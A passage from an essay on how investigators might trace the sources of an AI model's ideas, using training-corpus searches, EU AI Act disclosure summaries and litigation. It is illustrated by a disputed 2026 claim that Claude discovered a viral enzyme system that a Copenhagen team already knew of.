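The easiest substitute is a web search. Google's Gemini app can find web pages similar to parts of an answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that Google Search changes constantly and doesn't match Gemini's training data. If an investigator finds standing-to-be-wrong on a page that is clearly older than Claude's reply, the idea isn't new to humanity. It is much less certain that Claude learned from that page, because the page's owner may have blocked Anthropic's crawler or Anthropic may have filtered the page out. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence about Claude, since the original page may have disappeared.

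An open corpus stays the same, but its builders' choices limit what a search can find. Most of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from DataComp-LM, a research project that started with about 240 trillion tokens of web text from before 2023 and kept fewer than 4 trillion. Its filter favoured text resembling clear explanations, so it could easily have discarded a nurse's angry forum post about children's assent. A company that doesn't release its training data could have kept that post, and a newer model could also have learned from an essay written in 2024.

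A match in the open corpus is more informative. DataComp-LM used a web archive that any company can download, so an earlier statement found there was probably available to Anthropic too. But even a complete search of OLMo 2's corpus would cover only part of Claude's training data.

The company that trained the model could search the text the model learned from, perhaps with the core of OLMoTrace, which is free software. If it found an earlier statement of the idea, it could name the source, and anyone could then read it. If it reported finding nothing, outsiders would have to trust that it had searched the text from every stage of training and looked for restatements as well as exact phrases.

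Outsiders could test the company's search by submitting restatements of arguments from widely copied web pages, mixed with unpublished arguments. The company would still have reasons not to search thoroughly, since a match could spoil an announcement or support a copyright claim.

The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market in August 2025. On the European Commission's template, they must name the main public datasets and say whether they used licensed material, their users' data or text generated by other models. For text collected from the web, large companies must list the top 10 per cent of website domains, ranked by how much content they took from each.

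The summary can show that a company collected text from a journal's website, but not that it collected a particular article. A small blog by a paediatric nurse would probably be among the 90 per cent of domains that the company doesn't have to list. The size of the text is also vague, because one of the template's three bands runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A summary can help an investigator decide where to search, but it can't show whether the corpus contains a particular moral idea.

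Courts can order companies to reveal much more. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided. They told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work. Such an inspection lets outsiders search the actual training text, which none of the other substitutes can do. But the lawyers look for their clients' work, and confidentiality rules usually stop them from publishing what else they see.

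An ethicist whose idea turned up in a chatbot's answer could rarely get a court to order an inspection of the training data, because copyright protects wording and not ideas. If the model restated her argument in new words, she would have little basis for a lawsuit, so a judge would have no reason to order one. Inspections are therefore least likely for the restatements that are hardest to find by searching.

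Other people's lawsuits can still help. In a 2025 ruling in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a judge disclosed that the company had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The later settlement came with a public list of nearly half a million books. An investigator could check that list for a book on children's rights and then read the book for the argument. Finding the argument there would show that Anthropic had downloaded a copy of a book containing it, but not that Claude had trained on that book.

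### An unpublished finding about viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now a gene-editing tool, as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic called it ART and thought Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner.

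Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team already knew about them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which quotes his New York Times interview, reports that he first encountered the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models.

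He told CNN that the two discoveries were "essentially the same finding". In an interview with Turkey's Anadolu Agency, reported in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said they involved the same genes in the same viruses. He added that Claude could read parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages through extensions.

Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he acknowledges he can't show whether it contributed to Claude's result. He thinks it more plausible that Claude relied heavily on earlier science and human direction, because Anthropic had asked about a narrow class of enzymes and experts had already prepared the data. Even if Claude had worked independently of his team, he would call the result AI-assisted research rather than an autonomous discovery.

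Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) cites transcripts of the agents' sessions, in which Claude found the system by examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The paper links this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

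A search of published text can't settle this dispute. Mestre never published his drafts, so the search finds nothing whether or not Anthropic trained Claude on them. An empty result therefore doesn't change the probability that Anthropic did, however good the search is.

Finding an earlier publication wouldn't show how Claude found ART either, because Claude might still have learned about it from the drafts or worked it out from the DNA. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." His remark suggests that researchers could find ART in more than one way, but it doesn't show which way Claude did.

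The close match between the findings is good evidence that both concern the same system, but weak evidence of copying, because anyone who examines the same viruses will find the same genes. A mistake from Mestre's drafts that reappeared in Claude's report would be much stronger evidence of copying, like one of Rural's fictitious telephone listings. The names don't suggest copying, since Mestre's team called the systems "jumbotrons".

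Anthropic's session transcripts are useful evidence of what the agents did during those 21 hours, including whether they opened anyone's files, but like Aletheia's logs, they can't show what the model had learned beforehand. A model trained on the drafts might also have examined the DNA and noticed the repeats, and been more likely to treat them as important. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, though, and Anthropic's denial is specific enough for an auditor with access to its training records to check.

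The auditor would need to look for text from Mestre's account in the data from every stage of Mythos 5's training, including any data that other models generated from user conversations. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model it finished training before Mestre's team shared the findings. If the older model found the same system, Claude could have found it without the drafts. If it didn't, that might be because it is a weaker model and not because it lacked the drafts.

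The team's dated files could help answer the separate question of who was first. A patent examiner would ignore confidential drafts, but ART was not historically new in Boden's sense if Mestre's team had already recognised it, even in private.

Mestre wants AI companies to get researchers' explicit consent, keep training data clearly separate from data that a model uses only to answer, and let researchers check which connected services the model can read. Ethicists who discuss unpublished work with chatbots have the same interest in these safeguards. If a doctoral student had shown Claude a draft chapter proposing that children have a standing to be wrong, no search of published text would find that chapter. The student would also find it harder than Mestre did to show that the two ideas were the same, because there would be no genes to compare.
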